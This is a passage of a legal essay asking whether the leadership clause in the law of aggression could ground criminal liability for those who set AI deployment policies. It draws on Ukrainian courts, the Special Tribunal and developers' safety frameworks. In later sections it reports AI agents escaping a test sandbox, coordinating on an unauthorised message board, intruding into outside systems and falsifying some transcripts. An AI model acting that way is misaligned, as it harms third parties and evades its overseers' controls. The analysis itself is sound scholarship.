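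The executives are outside the clause if their company's contribution must be indispensable to *forming* the policy, because they took no part in the deliberations, but inside it if it is enough that ministers would have decided differently without the system. Hajdin's definition refers to forming a policy, but much of the supporting argument depends on cause and effect and does not require a voice in the decision itself. Hajdin draws the line with the help of Judge Hebert's remark that the IG Farben directors' activities were indispensable to equipping the German war machine, and treats providing the means without which there would have been no aggression as a form of control. Another example is a newspaper editor whose coverage wins the public consent that a government needs for war, while somebody else takes the decision.

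Read as a test of cause and effect, then, the criterion does cover a supplier with no say. It would also cover the owner of the only mine producing a metal that the missiles require. But it excludes people who plainly belong at the policy level, because it measures how hard a person would have been to replace rather than how much power they had. If five votes in a cabinet of nine are enough for war and all nine ministers vote in favour, no minister's vote is indispensable, since eight would remain without it. The test would also exclude an arms maker who pressed for war at every meeting but whose factory had three capable rivals.

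The High Command judges required knowledge and position separately. A defender of the criterion could argue that the innocent mine owner will be acquitted anyway for lack of knowledge, but if knowledge alone separated the guilty from the innocent, the leadership clause would be unnecessary.

A better answer is that an irreplaceable supplier has a veto. In deciding who is a principal, the Court treats the ability to frustrate a crime as control over it, and Article 8 bis requires the accused to be in a position of control, whether or not they fully used it. An AI company that runs the system on its own computers could halt the invasion by switching the system off, perhaps more surely than a dissenting minister could. The veto is weaker if the company has handed over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because the army can then run it without the company. It is weaker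 still if the government can requisition the system by law.

Even a strong veto of this kind gives the supplier power over only one product. The dockworkers who load the tanks might have the same power if they all refused together, and nobody would say they control the state's military action. The criterion would be easier to defend if it also required the supplier to have taken part in deciding the policy, for instance by bargaining with ministers over whether and when to attack. But it would then come close to McDougall's requirement of a decisive say.

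### Ukraine's courts and the Special Tribunal

The International Criminal Court has never tried anyone for aggression, so no judgment settles these arguments. Courts are most likely to have to decide them in cases arising from the war in Ukraine, but the International Criminal Court cannot try aggression by nationals of non-member states such as Russia unless the UN Security Council refers the situation, and Russia can veto a referral.

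The Ukrainian Supreme Court's ruling of February 2024 read a leadership clause into a criminal code that, like those of Poland and Lithuania, contains none. The summary in Ukrainian Judiciary's *The Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court defined the characteristics* (2024) lists three kinds of people who can commit the crime, whether their power comes from an office or from their actual position in society:

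- those who can effectively control or direct political or military action
- those who can significantly influence political, military, economic, financial, informational or other processes, in their own country or abroad
- those who direct particular areas of political or military action.

According to Chlevickaitė and colleagues, the court had in mind heads of state and government, members of parliament, party leaders, diplomats, security chiefs and military commanders. It overturned the defendants' aggression convictions but, as Ukrainian Judiciary reports, left in place their convictions under the articles on breaking the laws of war and on illegal armed groups. The ruling is a clear modern example of the follower exclusion.

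The ruling is much less strict about who counts as a leader, and Lemos describes its standard as broader than the Rome Statute's. On its own, the criterion of significant influence over financial or informational processes would cover a central banker or the owner of a large social network, whether or not they had anything to do with the war. The connection to the war has to come from the court's further requirement of a decisive role in the policy. Stanislav Kravchenko, the head of the Supreme Court, has said that responsibility extends beyond the highest political and military leadership, and Sud.ua, a legal news site, reported this as including business. Mykola Mazur, a judge on the court, has explained that courts have some freedom because Ukraine's article does not define who can commit the crime (talk summarised by Ukrainian Judiciary).

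Trial courts have used some of that freedom. They have issued six verdicts on aggression since the full-scale invasion began in 2022, all in the defendants' absence, according to *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression*. Five concern people with high government or military authority. The sixth concerns the captain of a cargo ship, who is hard to fit into any version of a leadership clause. The law may soon change. *Main Provisions of the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2026) sets out a July 2026 proposal to rewrite the article in line with the Rome Statute.

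Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, agreed in June 2025 to create a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. It is the first international tribunal for this crime since Nuremberg and Tokyo (*Tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026). Its Statute, published by the Council of Europe, repeats the wording of Article 8 bis(1), including the leadership clause. It further narrows who can be prosecuted by letting the tribunal try only those who bear "the greatest responsibility".

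The tribunal's Statute also lists fewer ways to take part in the crime than the Rome Statute does. It covers leaders who planned, instigated, ordered, committed or attempted the crime, but not those who aided and abetted it. The judges may turn to customary international law where accepted standards require it, and Chlevickaitė and colleagues expect them to need it on forms of liability. A prosecutor might then argue that customary law covers aiding. But since the list includes instigating, the omission of aiding looks deliberate, and defendants would have a strong objection to a form of liability that the tribunal's Statute does not mention.

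In early December 2026 the tribunal still exists mainly on paper. On 15 May, 36 states and the European Union adopted the agreement under which they would fund and oversee it, but the agreement is not yet in force. Under the decision in Council of Europe's *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026), the number of members that have completed their national procedures must be "higher than 16", and the members must find the budget acceptable, with the consent of the largest contributors. Ukraine became the tenth to finish when President Zelensky signed the necessary law on 28 November, according to BlackSeaNews' *Зеленський підписав закон про приєднання України до Керівного комітету Спецтрибуналу*. The other nine are Britain, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. Read literally, the decision requires at least seven more. The usual figure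 is six, as in UNN's *До запуску Спецтрибуналу за агресію рф бракує 6 ратифікацій* (2026), which fits a threshold of exactly 16.

When *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"* (2026) appeared in June, the tribunal had no judges, prosecutor or final budget. Council of Europe officials hoped to settle the budget by the beginning of 2027. The article explains that the pre-trial judge will not confirm any indictment of Russia's president, prime minister or foreign minister and will suspend the proceedings, because international law gives the holders of those offices personal immunity. They are also among the easiest defendants to fit into the leadership clause. If they remain in office, the first trials will concern generals, other ministers or advisers, and the judges will have to decide how much power "control" requires. Their decisions may give the clause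 its first worked examples.

### Could an AI supplier commit aggression?

Executives who supply AI to an aggressor state could themselves be guilty of aggression only if they meet the leadership clause. The table shows whether four executives of the company that makes the route-planning system meet it under each reading. For those marked "Yes", a prosecutor would still have to prove that the state committed aggression and that the executive took part with the required state of mind.

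| The executive | Shape or influence (American trials) | Heller | McDougall | Hajdin | Nerlich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a system that rivals could also supply | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sells the only adequate system, with no say in the policy | Probably not | No | No | Yes, if causing the decision is enough | Probably not |
| Advises ministers on whether to invade, without holding office | Yes, if they listen | No | Only with a decisive say | Yes, if the advice was indispensable | Possibly |
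| Also serves as defence minister | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are inferences, since none of the scholars was writing about AI. Heller's "no" for the adviser is inferred from the claim that private economic actors can never meet the test, and Nerlich does not discuss people outside the state. The readings agree in the first and last rows, which may be the most common cases. On every reading, an executive who sells a useful product to an army does not commit aggression, but an executive who also holds high office can commit it.

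Ukraine's courts might be more willing to convict. An executive whose system sorts a country's intelligence or shapes what its public reads arguably influences informational processes significantly, and the dispute would then be over whether that person's role in the war policy was decisive. A conviction at the Special Tribunal is unlikely even on Hajdin's reading, which would make the supplier an accomplice, because the tribunal's Statute does not list assisting among the ways to commit the crime. A supplier is also unlikely to be seen as bearing the greatest responsibility when the people who ordered the invasion can be prosecuted.

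Many AI suppliers would be foreign to the aggressor state, which brings in Heller's other excluded group, officials of states that assist another state's aggression. A minister who approved the export would control the actions of the supplier's state, not the aggressor's. The problem already arises in Ukraine's case, because Belarus let Russia use its territory and North Korea sent troops. If it is hard to prosecute an official as an accomplice for lending territory for an attack, it would be even harder to prosecute one for licensing software.

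An executive who supplies an aggressor and knowingly helps its army commit war crimes can still be an accomplice to those crimes without having any power over the state.

The analogy does not depend on whether business leaders can meet the Rome Statute's test. An executive who sells AI to an army is an outsider to the state, and the dispute is about whether an outsider can have enough power over it. The proposed model replaces the state with the company and the head of government with the chief executive. McDougall's point that industrialists do not run the state gives no reason to doubt that they run their own companies. The model borrows the leadership clause to measure power inside an organisation, and it can use either standard to do so.

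### Who falls between the two standards

The choice of standard changes who within a company could be prosecuted. In the hospital case, the chief executive, who approved the release, would meet both standards. The engineer who switched off the warnings on instruction and the pharmacist who approved the order would meet neither, because they had no influence over the people who set the developer's policy. The head of safety, the investor and the board member would meet only the looser standard.

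The head of safety advised an eight-week delay and was at least heard, so they were in a position to shape or influence the policy. They also seem to have had control, under the Court's test for principals, if the developer's rules forbade any release without their signature, because they could then have stopped this one. If the record they signed only documented a decision the chief executive had already made, signing it was closer to clerical work. Under Nerlich's reading, the head of safety would probably be included in both cases, provided the post was senior enough to shape release decisions in general.

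The investor had no vote on the release but tied the funding to its date. That is clearly influence, and it would be enough under the looser standard. McDougall's reading of "control or direct" excludes the investor, just as it excludes a bank that lends to a government at war. Hajdin's test could include the investor. If the developer would have run out of money without the funding, and would have delayed the release but for the offer, then the offer was indispensable to the decision, even if the investor had never heard of the dosing errors. That ignorance would still prevent a conviction, but it is odd to say that such a person controlled the release.

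A board member most resembles a minister in a cabinet. A board can usually overrule or dismiss a chief executive, so its members have control together, but one member alone can only argue and vote. The footnote to the Rome Statute allows several people to hold the necessary position at once, but it doesn't settle whether each must be able to control the outcome alone. If each must, a company could ensure that only the chief executive met the test by giving its release decisions to a committee. If the chief executive had to accept the committee's vote, perhaps nobody would meet it. Under the looser standard, a committee wouldn't protect its members in this way, but every senior person with influence would become a possible defendant, including those who argued for caution.

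## Who controls a deployment policy

The judges in the High Command case excused people below the policy level partly because they had no power over the policy. That reason applies to AI only if a few people at a developer decide how to release a system and the rest of the staff cannot change their decision. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, a leading developer, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and of the societies that govern it. Developers' published rules show, up to a point, who makes those choices within each company.

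### The decisions in a deployment policy

A deployment policy combines at least six kinds of decision:

- *Thresholds.* The developer fixes how dangerous a capability has to be before it calls for extra safeguards, and then decides whether a given model has reached that point. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, Astra was the first model that the company placed at its "Critical" level.
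- *Release.* Somebody decides whether the system goes into use, and when. Use by the developer's own staff needs a decision too.
- *Access.* A system can go to everyone or only to some. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both releasing models to selected partners first.
- *Safeguards.* These include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block its output and, in the hospital case, warnings about doses.
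- *Monitoring.* The developer chooses how closely to watch a system in use and how much to spend on watching it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.
- *Halting.* Somebody must be able to stop the system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job.

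### OpenAI: one person decides

OpenAI's main rulebook for dangerous capabilities is its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive "or a person designated by them" makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, first reviews the test results and safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. It can't block a release, and the framework states that it has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members for one-year terms, chooses their chair, and may decide without the group. Changes to the framework, including its thresholds, go through the same process.

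The board has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. There is some evidence that the committee uses its position. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, treats this as an exercise of the committee's authority to delay releases. Kolter said "requested", which is weaker than "ordered", but a request carries weight when the people making it can have the decision reversed.

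OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A Japanese news article on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before each move to the next stage. The advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

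### Anthropic: two people decide

Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the two make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The officer also approves individual deployment decisions, reviews major contracts and decides how to interpret the policy.

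The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But they must approve the risk report themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Depending on the argument the company used, a director may therefore only receive notice of one release but share in the decision on the next.

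The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and the company needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

### What the rules leave open

Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's framework who approved a particular release, because the chief executive may have delegated the decision. Anthropic's sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If either can block a release, both control it, but if the chief executive prevails, the officer is closer to an adviser.

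The rules also deal only with extreme dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, gives the example of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm. Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks. The hospital's medication agent killed one patient. A developer following these documents might well review the model underneath such an agent, but it would check whether the model could help with weapons or hacking, not whether it could cause an overdose. An ordinary product team could release the agent itself. A prosecutor in the hospital case would need emails, minutes and approval records to learn who decided to release it.

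AI companies mostly set their own rules, even for extreme dangers. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such dangers in 2025, and found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, so the chief executive's final say may be changed or removed.

### What carries over from aggression

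On paper, decisions about the largest releases look much like those the High Command judges had in mind. One or two people make them, backed by a board, before the acts they govern take place. For example, a chief executive approves a medication agent once, and the hospital then puts 10,000 orders a day through it.

Deployment decisions leave better records than Hitler's secret meetings did. OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. It also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Anthropic gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that comes before staff use a model. More records may follow, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before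 any frontier training run of a certain type continues. But the threat of prosecution could lead executives to write down less of their reasoning, and some IG Farben defendants had company records destroyed.

It is harder to say whether subordinates can change the policy, because some of them can stop a system. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in training at OpenAI got through a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

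If a security engineer on the night shift may order a job stopped, that power gives the engineer control over the job under the International Criminal Court's test for principals. But the engineer doesn't control the deployment policy, because management can restart the job in the morning and change the rule on who may stop it. The useful question for a deployment policy is whether a person's refusal would have been final. OpenAI's board meets that test, unlike the engineer, because nobody in the company can overrule the board.

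### Where the comparison is weaker

An army has one government above it, but a deployed AI system usually has at least two organisations. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, separates the choices behind a system into layers. The developer picks the training data and shapes the model's general behaviour. Another company often then chooses the setting, the audience, the standing instructions and which safeguards to use, if any. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly asks governments to make developers, hosting services, deploying companies and users each secure the systems they control. A developer has an obvious interest in spreading duties this way, but the division matches how the products work.

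The law of aggression can accommodate control that is split between organisations. When two states attack a third together, each has its own leaders. The Allied law for the later Nuremberg trials covered high officials and industrialists of Germany's allies as well as Germany's own. A hospital that uses a developer's AI system can likewise have its own policymakers. Its manager may decide how many orders each pharmacist has to check, and that decision may matter as much to the patient as anything the developer does. An offence that covered only developers would treat the manager as a follower of a company the manager does not work for.

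Deployment policies also change more often than war aims do. OpenAI says it can now improve its models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May, and a fifth took effect in July. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, not with every release, so many changes happen between senior reviews.

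The High Command judges allowed for continuing decisions, since a government at war keeps deciding whether to go on. Small technical changes are harder to treat this way because fairly junior people make them. OpenAI's framework calls for a new review when a significant change makes the last one out of date, and the advisory group settles doubtful cases. This suggests a workable rule under which the person who sets the limits for a setting is making policy, and a person who may only adjust it within those limits is carrying policy out. The rule fails if nobody set any limits, as may happen at a small company. A junior engineer could then have made the policy by default, with more power than the job title suggests.

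Boards and investors also make it harder to identify who controls a deployment policy. Anthropic began presenting a planned share offering to investors on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page. Shareholders can put pressure on a release date without seeing a test result, and Hilbert lists investors alongside developers as the people who set a system's basic objective. The problem of how to treat this kind of influence led the Rome Statute's negotiators to drop "shape or influence".

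A developer loses most of its power over a model when it publishes the weights. Anybody can then run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and ignore the developer's wishes. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes such models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. A court would have to judge the policy-setters' position as it stood on the day of publication, because after that they can no longer monitor the model, restrict access to it or halt its use. They would still be at the policy level, since making an irreversible decision is, if anything, a greater exercise of power than making a reversible one. But their link to harm is weaker when the harm depends on what a stranger later did to the model.

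Governments also try to influence how developers release their systems. Bechrakis's *Code of War* describes a dispute between Anthropic and the United States Department of Defense. Anthropic refused to let its model Claude conduct mass surveillance of Americans or power weapons that act without any human involvement. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic still refused, the department labelled it a "supply chain risk", which excluded it from defence procurement. A federal judge blocked the label on 26 March 2026. Officials with such leverage arguably met the shape-or-influence standard, but they did not control the policy, because Anthropic kept its limits.

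The answer would change if an official's approval became a legal condition of release. The official would then have a veto, so the approval would be indispensable under Hajdin's test. It would be strange to make regulators principals in the offences of the companies they regulate, so a statute would have to exclude them expressly. Needing approval would not make the chief executive a follower, since the company could still choose not to release the system. An order to supply it would be different, because the executive might then have no real choice. Britain has neither power. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's rules.

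### Shared decisions and convenient scapegoats

One objection to the model is that no single person is responsible for a release at a large company. The safety team tests, lawyers advise, product managers press for a date, and the chief executive approves what subordinates propose. Hilbert lists how to divide liability among the many people who build one system as one of four gaps in current law. The suggested answer is to trace each person's decisions and divide liability accordingly. That works for damages, which a court can split by percentage, but a criminal verdict can't be divided that way.

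The High Command judges and the drafters of the Rome Statute both allowed for several leaders to be liable for the same aggression. If two executives must both sign a release, each can stop it, and neither is excused by the other's signature. Majority votes are harder because one member's vote may not have changed the outcome. A legislature could solve this by treating every member of a body with the final say as holding that body's power. Members who voted against the release would still meet the position requirement, so their protection from liability would have to come from the conduct requirement.

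The second objection is that companies would game the rule. If criminal liability followed the title of responsible officer, a company could give the title to somebody expendable, who would go to prison for decisions that others had made.

Responsibility should depend on power rather than title, as it did for the generals in the High Command case. At AI companies, titles are weak evidence of power. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI still had a team assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI said it remained. If outsiders cannot establish whether a team exists, they can hardly tell from its leader's title what that leader was able to stop.

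Formally, Anthropic's officer has real power and the chair of OpenAI's advisory group does not. A court would also want to know whether the officer has ever refused a release, whether the refusal held, and whether the chief executive could have replaced the officer to get a different answer. A chief executive who delegates the final decision remains at the policy level as long as they can take it back. The delegate reaches that level only if they are free to refuse.

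Basing liability on actual power rather than title has drawbacks. Power is harder to prove, so prosecutors would depend on insiders. Employees would also find it harder to know in advance whether the offence applies to them, and criminal law should give fair warning. A legislature could require developers to register who holds each of the six kinds of decision. The register would give fair warning to the people on it, but courts would need to treat it as evidence and remain free to find that someone else was actually in charge.

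### The seven people in the hospital case

The table applies three standards to the people in the hospital case: the American tribunals' "shape or influence", the Rome Statute's "control or direct" and Hajdin's test of indispensable contribution to the policy. The hospital manager appears twice because the developer and the hospital each had a policy. The answers concern only a person's position, so a "yes" does not mean the person is guilty.

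| Person | Shape or influence | Control or direct | Indispensable contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board member | Yes | Only jointly with the rest of the board | Only if one vote would have changed the result |
| Head of safety | Yes | Only if the release needed their signature | Only if the release needed their signature |
| Engineer | No | No | No, if a colleague would have followed the same instruction |
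| Investor | Yes | No | Yes, if the developer would have waited without the money |
| Hospital manager, developer's policy | Probably not | No | No, unless the developer released the agent only for this hospital |
| Hospital manager, hospital's policy | Yes | Yes, if the hospital left the purchase and staffing to them | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pharmacist | No | No | No |

The pharmacist's row shows why it matters whether the test is applied to the death or to the policy. The patient would not have received the drug without the pharmacist's approval, so that approval was indispensable to the death, but it contributed nothing to either organisation's policy.

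Of the three standards, "control or direct" best fits the argument from power, because a person who controls a policy clearly could have changed it. The looser standard also covers people who only advise, and Hajdin's can cover a remote investor. To work inside a company, the stricter "control or direct" standard must also cover the members of a body that decides together and anyone whose refusal would have stopped the release.

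None of the seven is identified as the person who told the engineer to switch off the warnings. Safeguards are part of a deployment policy, and whoever gave that instruction may have had more control over this patient's safety than the board member or the investor. The table is complete if it was the chief executive, but if it was a product manager with authority over the agent's settings, an eighth person may belong at the policy level. A prosecutor who worked only from the release record would miss that person.

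## What would count as the underlying wrong

A president who controls an army commits aggression only if the state does something unlawful, and that act is the underlying wrong. The Nuremberg judges excused followers partly because the policy behind a war, not the fighting itself, made the war criminal. An AI offence based on the same reasoning would require both control over a deployment policy and something that makes the policy criminal. The analogy is weakest here, because international law has a general ban on the use of force, but there is no similar ban on releasing an AI system.

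### "Character, gravity and scale"

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with narrow exceptions such as self-defence. A state that breaks this rule is responsible for the breach, but the breach alone does not make its leaders criminals. The Rome Statute and the Council of Europe's Statute for the Special Tribunal both add two conditions. First, the state must commit an act of aggression, which means using armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter. Second, the act must be a "manifest" violation of the Charter by its "character, gravity and scale".

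Character concerns the kind of force and the legal case for it. Lawyers usually take "character" to exclude uses of force whose legality is seriously disputed, such as an intervention to stop a massacre. Gravity concerns the consequences, and scale concerns the size of the operation. These two exclude a patrol that strays across a border and exchanges fire. The states that adopted the definition at Kampala also agreed that none of the three could be enough by itself. The official elements of the crime treat "manifest" as an objective test, so a leader's sincere belief that the war was lawful does not affect whether the test is met.

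The usual explanation for the threshold is that states wanted criminal trials only for clear and serious cases. Without the threshold, a court would have to resolve the most contested questions in the law on the use of force while deciding whether to imprison somebody. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression had already let the Security Council disregard acts that were not grave enough.

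In applying the test, the Special Tribunal's judges must take into account the 1974 definition and the General Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine, one of which describes Russian operations on a scale unseen in Europe for decades. International Law Blog calls the link between the individual's act and the state's act a key feature of the Kampala definition, and warns that trying Belarusian or North Korean leaders for Russia's war would weaken that link. If an AI offence required the same link, executives would be liable only for their own organisation's policy.

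Under Nuremberg law, crimes against peace covered both wars of aggression and wars in breach of treaties, but according to the United Nations review, the judges saw no need to examine the treaties once they had found the wars aggressive. The underlying wrong in an AI offence could likewise be either a general wrong or the breach of a specific rule.

### Why a capable system is not enough

In Schacht's case the judges declined to treat rearmament as criminal in itself, and the same reasoning applies to capable AI systems. A model that finds security flaws can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them. Building or releasing such a model is lawful unless a prosecutor can prove something more.

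At Nuremberg, preparations were criminal when they were part of a plan for an invasion, and the invasions had taken place. A developer seldom plans the harm its system causes, and there is usually no separate unlawful act, like an invasion, that makes the earlier preparations part of a crime. The release itself therefore has to be the wrong. At least four things might make it one: breach of a safety statute, breach of the developer's own published framework, serious harm, or grave danger.

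### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a hard case for all four. OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test, run with reduced safeguards, that measured how well the models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents entered other companies' systems while trying to pass the test, and describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

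OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI says some others refused.

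If people had carried out this intrusion, prosecutors could have brought obvious charges. But an AI agent cannot be a defendant, no outside customer was operating it, and the staff who started the test had not told it to break into anything. Slabe concludes that no criminal offence squarely fits. Anthropic then found three intrusions in its own past evaluations, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

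Two facts connect the incident to human decisions. OpenAI monitored many of its models' written reasoning, but not in these evaluations, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. An internal team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were. Both facts come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days there studying the agents' behaviour, but the company's own investigation was outside their remit.

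Hilbert argues that tracing liability through design decisions requires no new legal categories. But the legal routes Hilbert describes are product liability, agency law and the limits of legal protection for speech and online platforms, none of which provides a criminal offence for this case.

### Breach of a safety statute

The simplest candidate is the breach of a law written for AI. California's SB 53, the first state law of its kind according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and report on each new model. All covered developers must report critical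 safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for such a report.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a true prohibition because it bans certain practices, including social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Criminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
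| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | No |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Applicable since 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | No |

The Californian figure comes from Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and New York's starting date from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

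The weakness of the two American laws is that they mainly require disclosure. A company could release a very dangerous model, describe the danger truthfully and comply with both. New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The amended text signed in March 2026, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that version with duties to publish, report and register. The amendments also lowered the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm Akerman compares a similar Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks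 and leaves the public to judge them.

The European bans cover only particular uses of AI, so they resemble a treaty against poison gas more than the ban on aggressive war. They do not prohibit releasing an unsafe system for a legitimate purpose.

American law may not even have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

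In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found that they had. Wijk and colleagues report small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Deception is therefore easier to prove now, but the link to catastrophe is still doubtful. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and informed the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

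State statutes may also be an unstable basis for a crime. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the summer of 2026, would override the California, New York and Illinois rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. An offence defined as a breach of those rules would lose its content if the bill passed.

### Breach of the developer's own framework

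The underlying wrong could instead be a developer's breach of its own published safety framework. Suppose a company promises that outsiders will test every major model before release, and its chief executive releases one without that testing. Both American statutes already impose civil, but not criminal, penalties on a large developer that fails to comply with its framework. An offence based on such a breach would give policy-setters fair warning, since they usually wrote or approved the promise. It would also cover the use of models inside the company, which the statutes require frameworks to address.

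The difficulty is that the company chooses what to promise, whereas a head of government cannot unilaterally change the UN Charter's rules on the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California sets no minimum, so a company could state in its framework that it does almost nothing about a risk. A company can also abandon a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. It must give a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

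Criminal penalties would make this problem worse, because the developer with the most detailed promises would run the greatest risk of prosecution, and its lawyers would advise it to promise less. The Hugging Face incident also might not count as a breach. OpenAI's account describes safeguards that did not extend to some internal evaluations, which breaches a framework only if the framework promised to apply them there.

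### Serious harm above a threshold

A legislature could instead make serious harm the trigger, as in Slabe's proposed offence. It might borrow the American statutes' threshold for catastrophe, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Harm is visible, so prosecutors would not have to persuade a jury that something terrible might have happened.

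Harm alone does not establish a wrong. A war of self-defence can kill more people than a small war of aggression, but it is not criminal for that reason. In the law of aggression, harm corresponds to gravity and scale but not to character. An offence based on harm therefore needs a further element that distinguishes careless developers from careful ones whose systems still hurt people.

The single-incident rule creates another problem, because an AI system can harm many people in separate incidents. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of active users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made ill. But if a product injured even a small fraction of that number one at a time, it would not meet a test that requires 50 victims in one incident.

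According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of safety incident to those that result in harm. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained limited private data and injured nobody, so a high threshold of harm would exclude that case.

### Grave danger without harm

The underlying wrong could be creating danger, which criminal law often punishes even when nobody is hurt. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence, and many American states punish reckless endangerment. This candidate fits the Hugging Face incident best, since OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

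Punishing a dangerous deployment policy before it causes harm would go further than the law of aggression, which requires that the attack took place. Leaders who plan an invasion and then call it off have not committed the completed crime. A legislature that punished such policies would therefore need reasons beyond the analogy with aggression.

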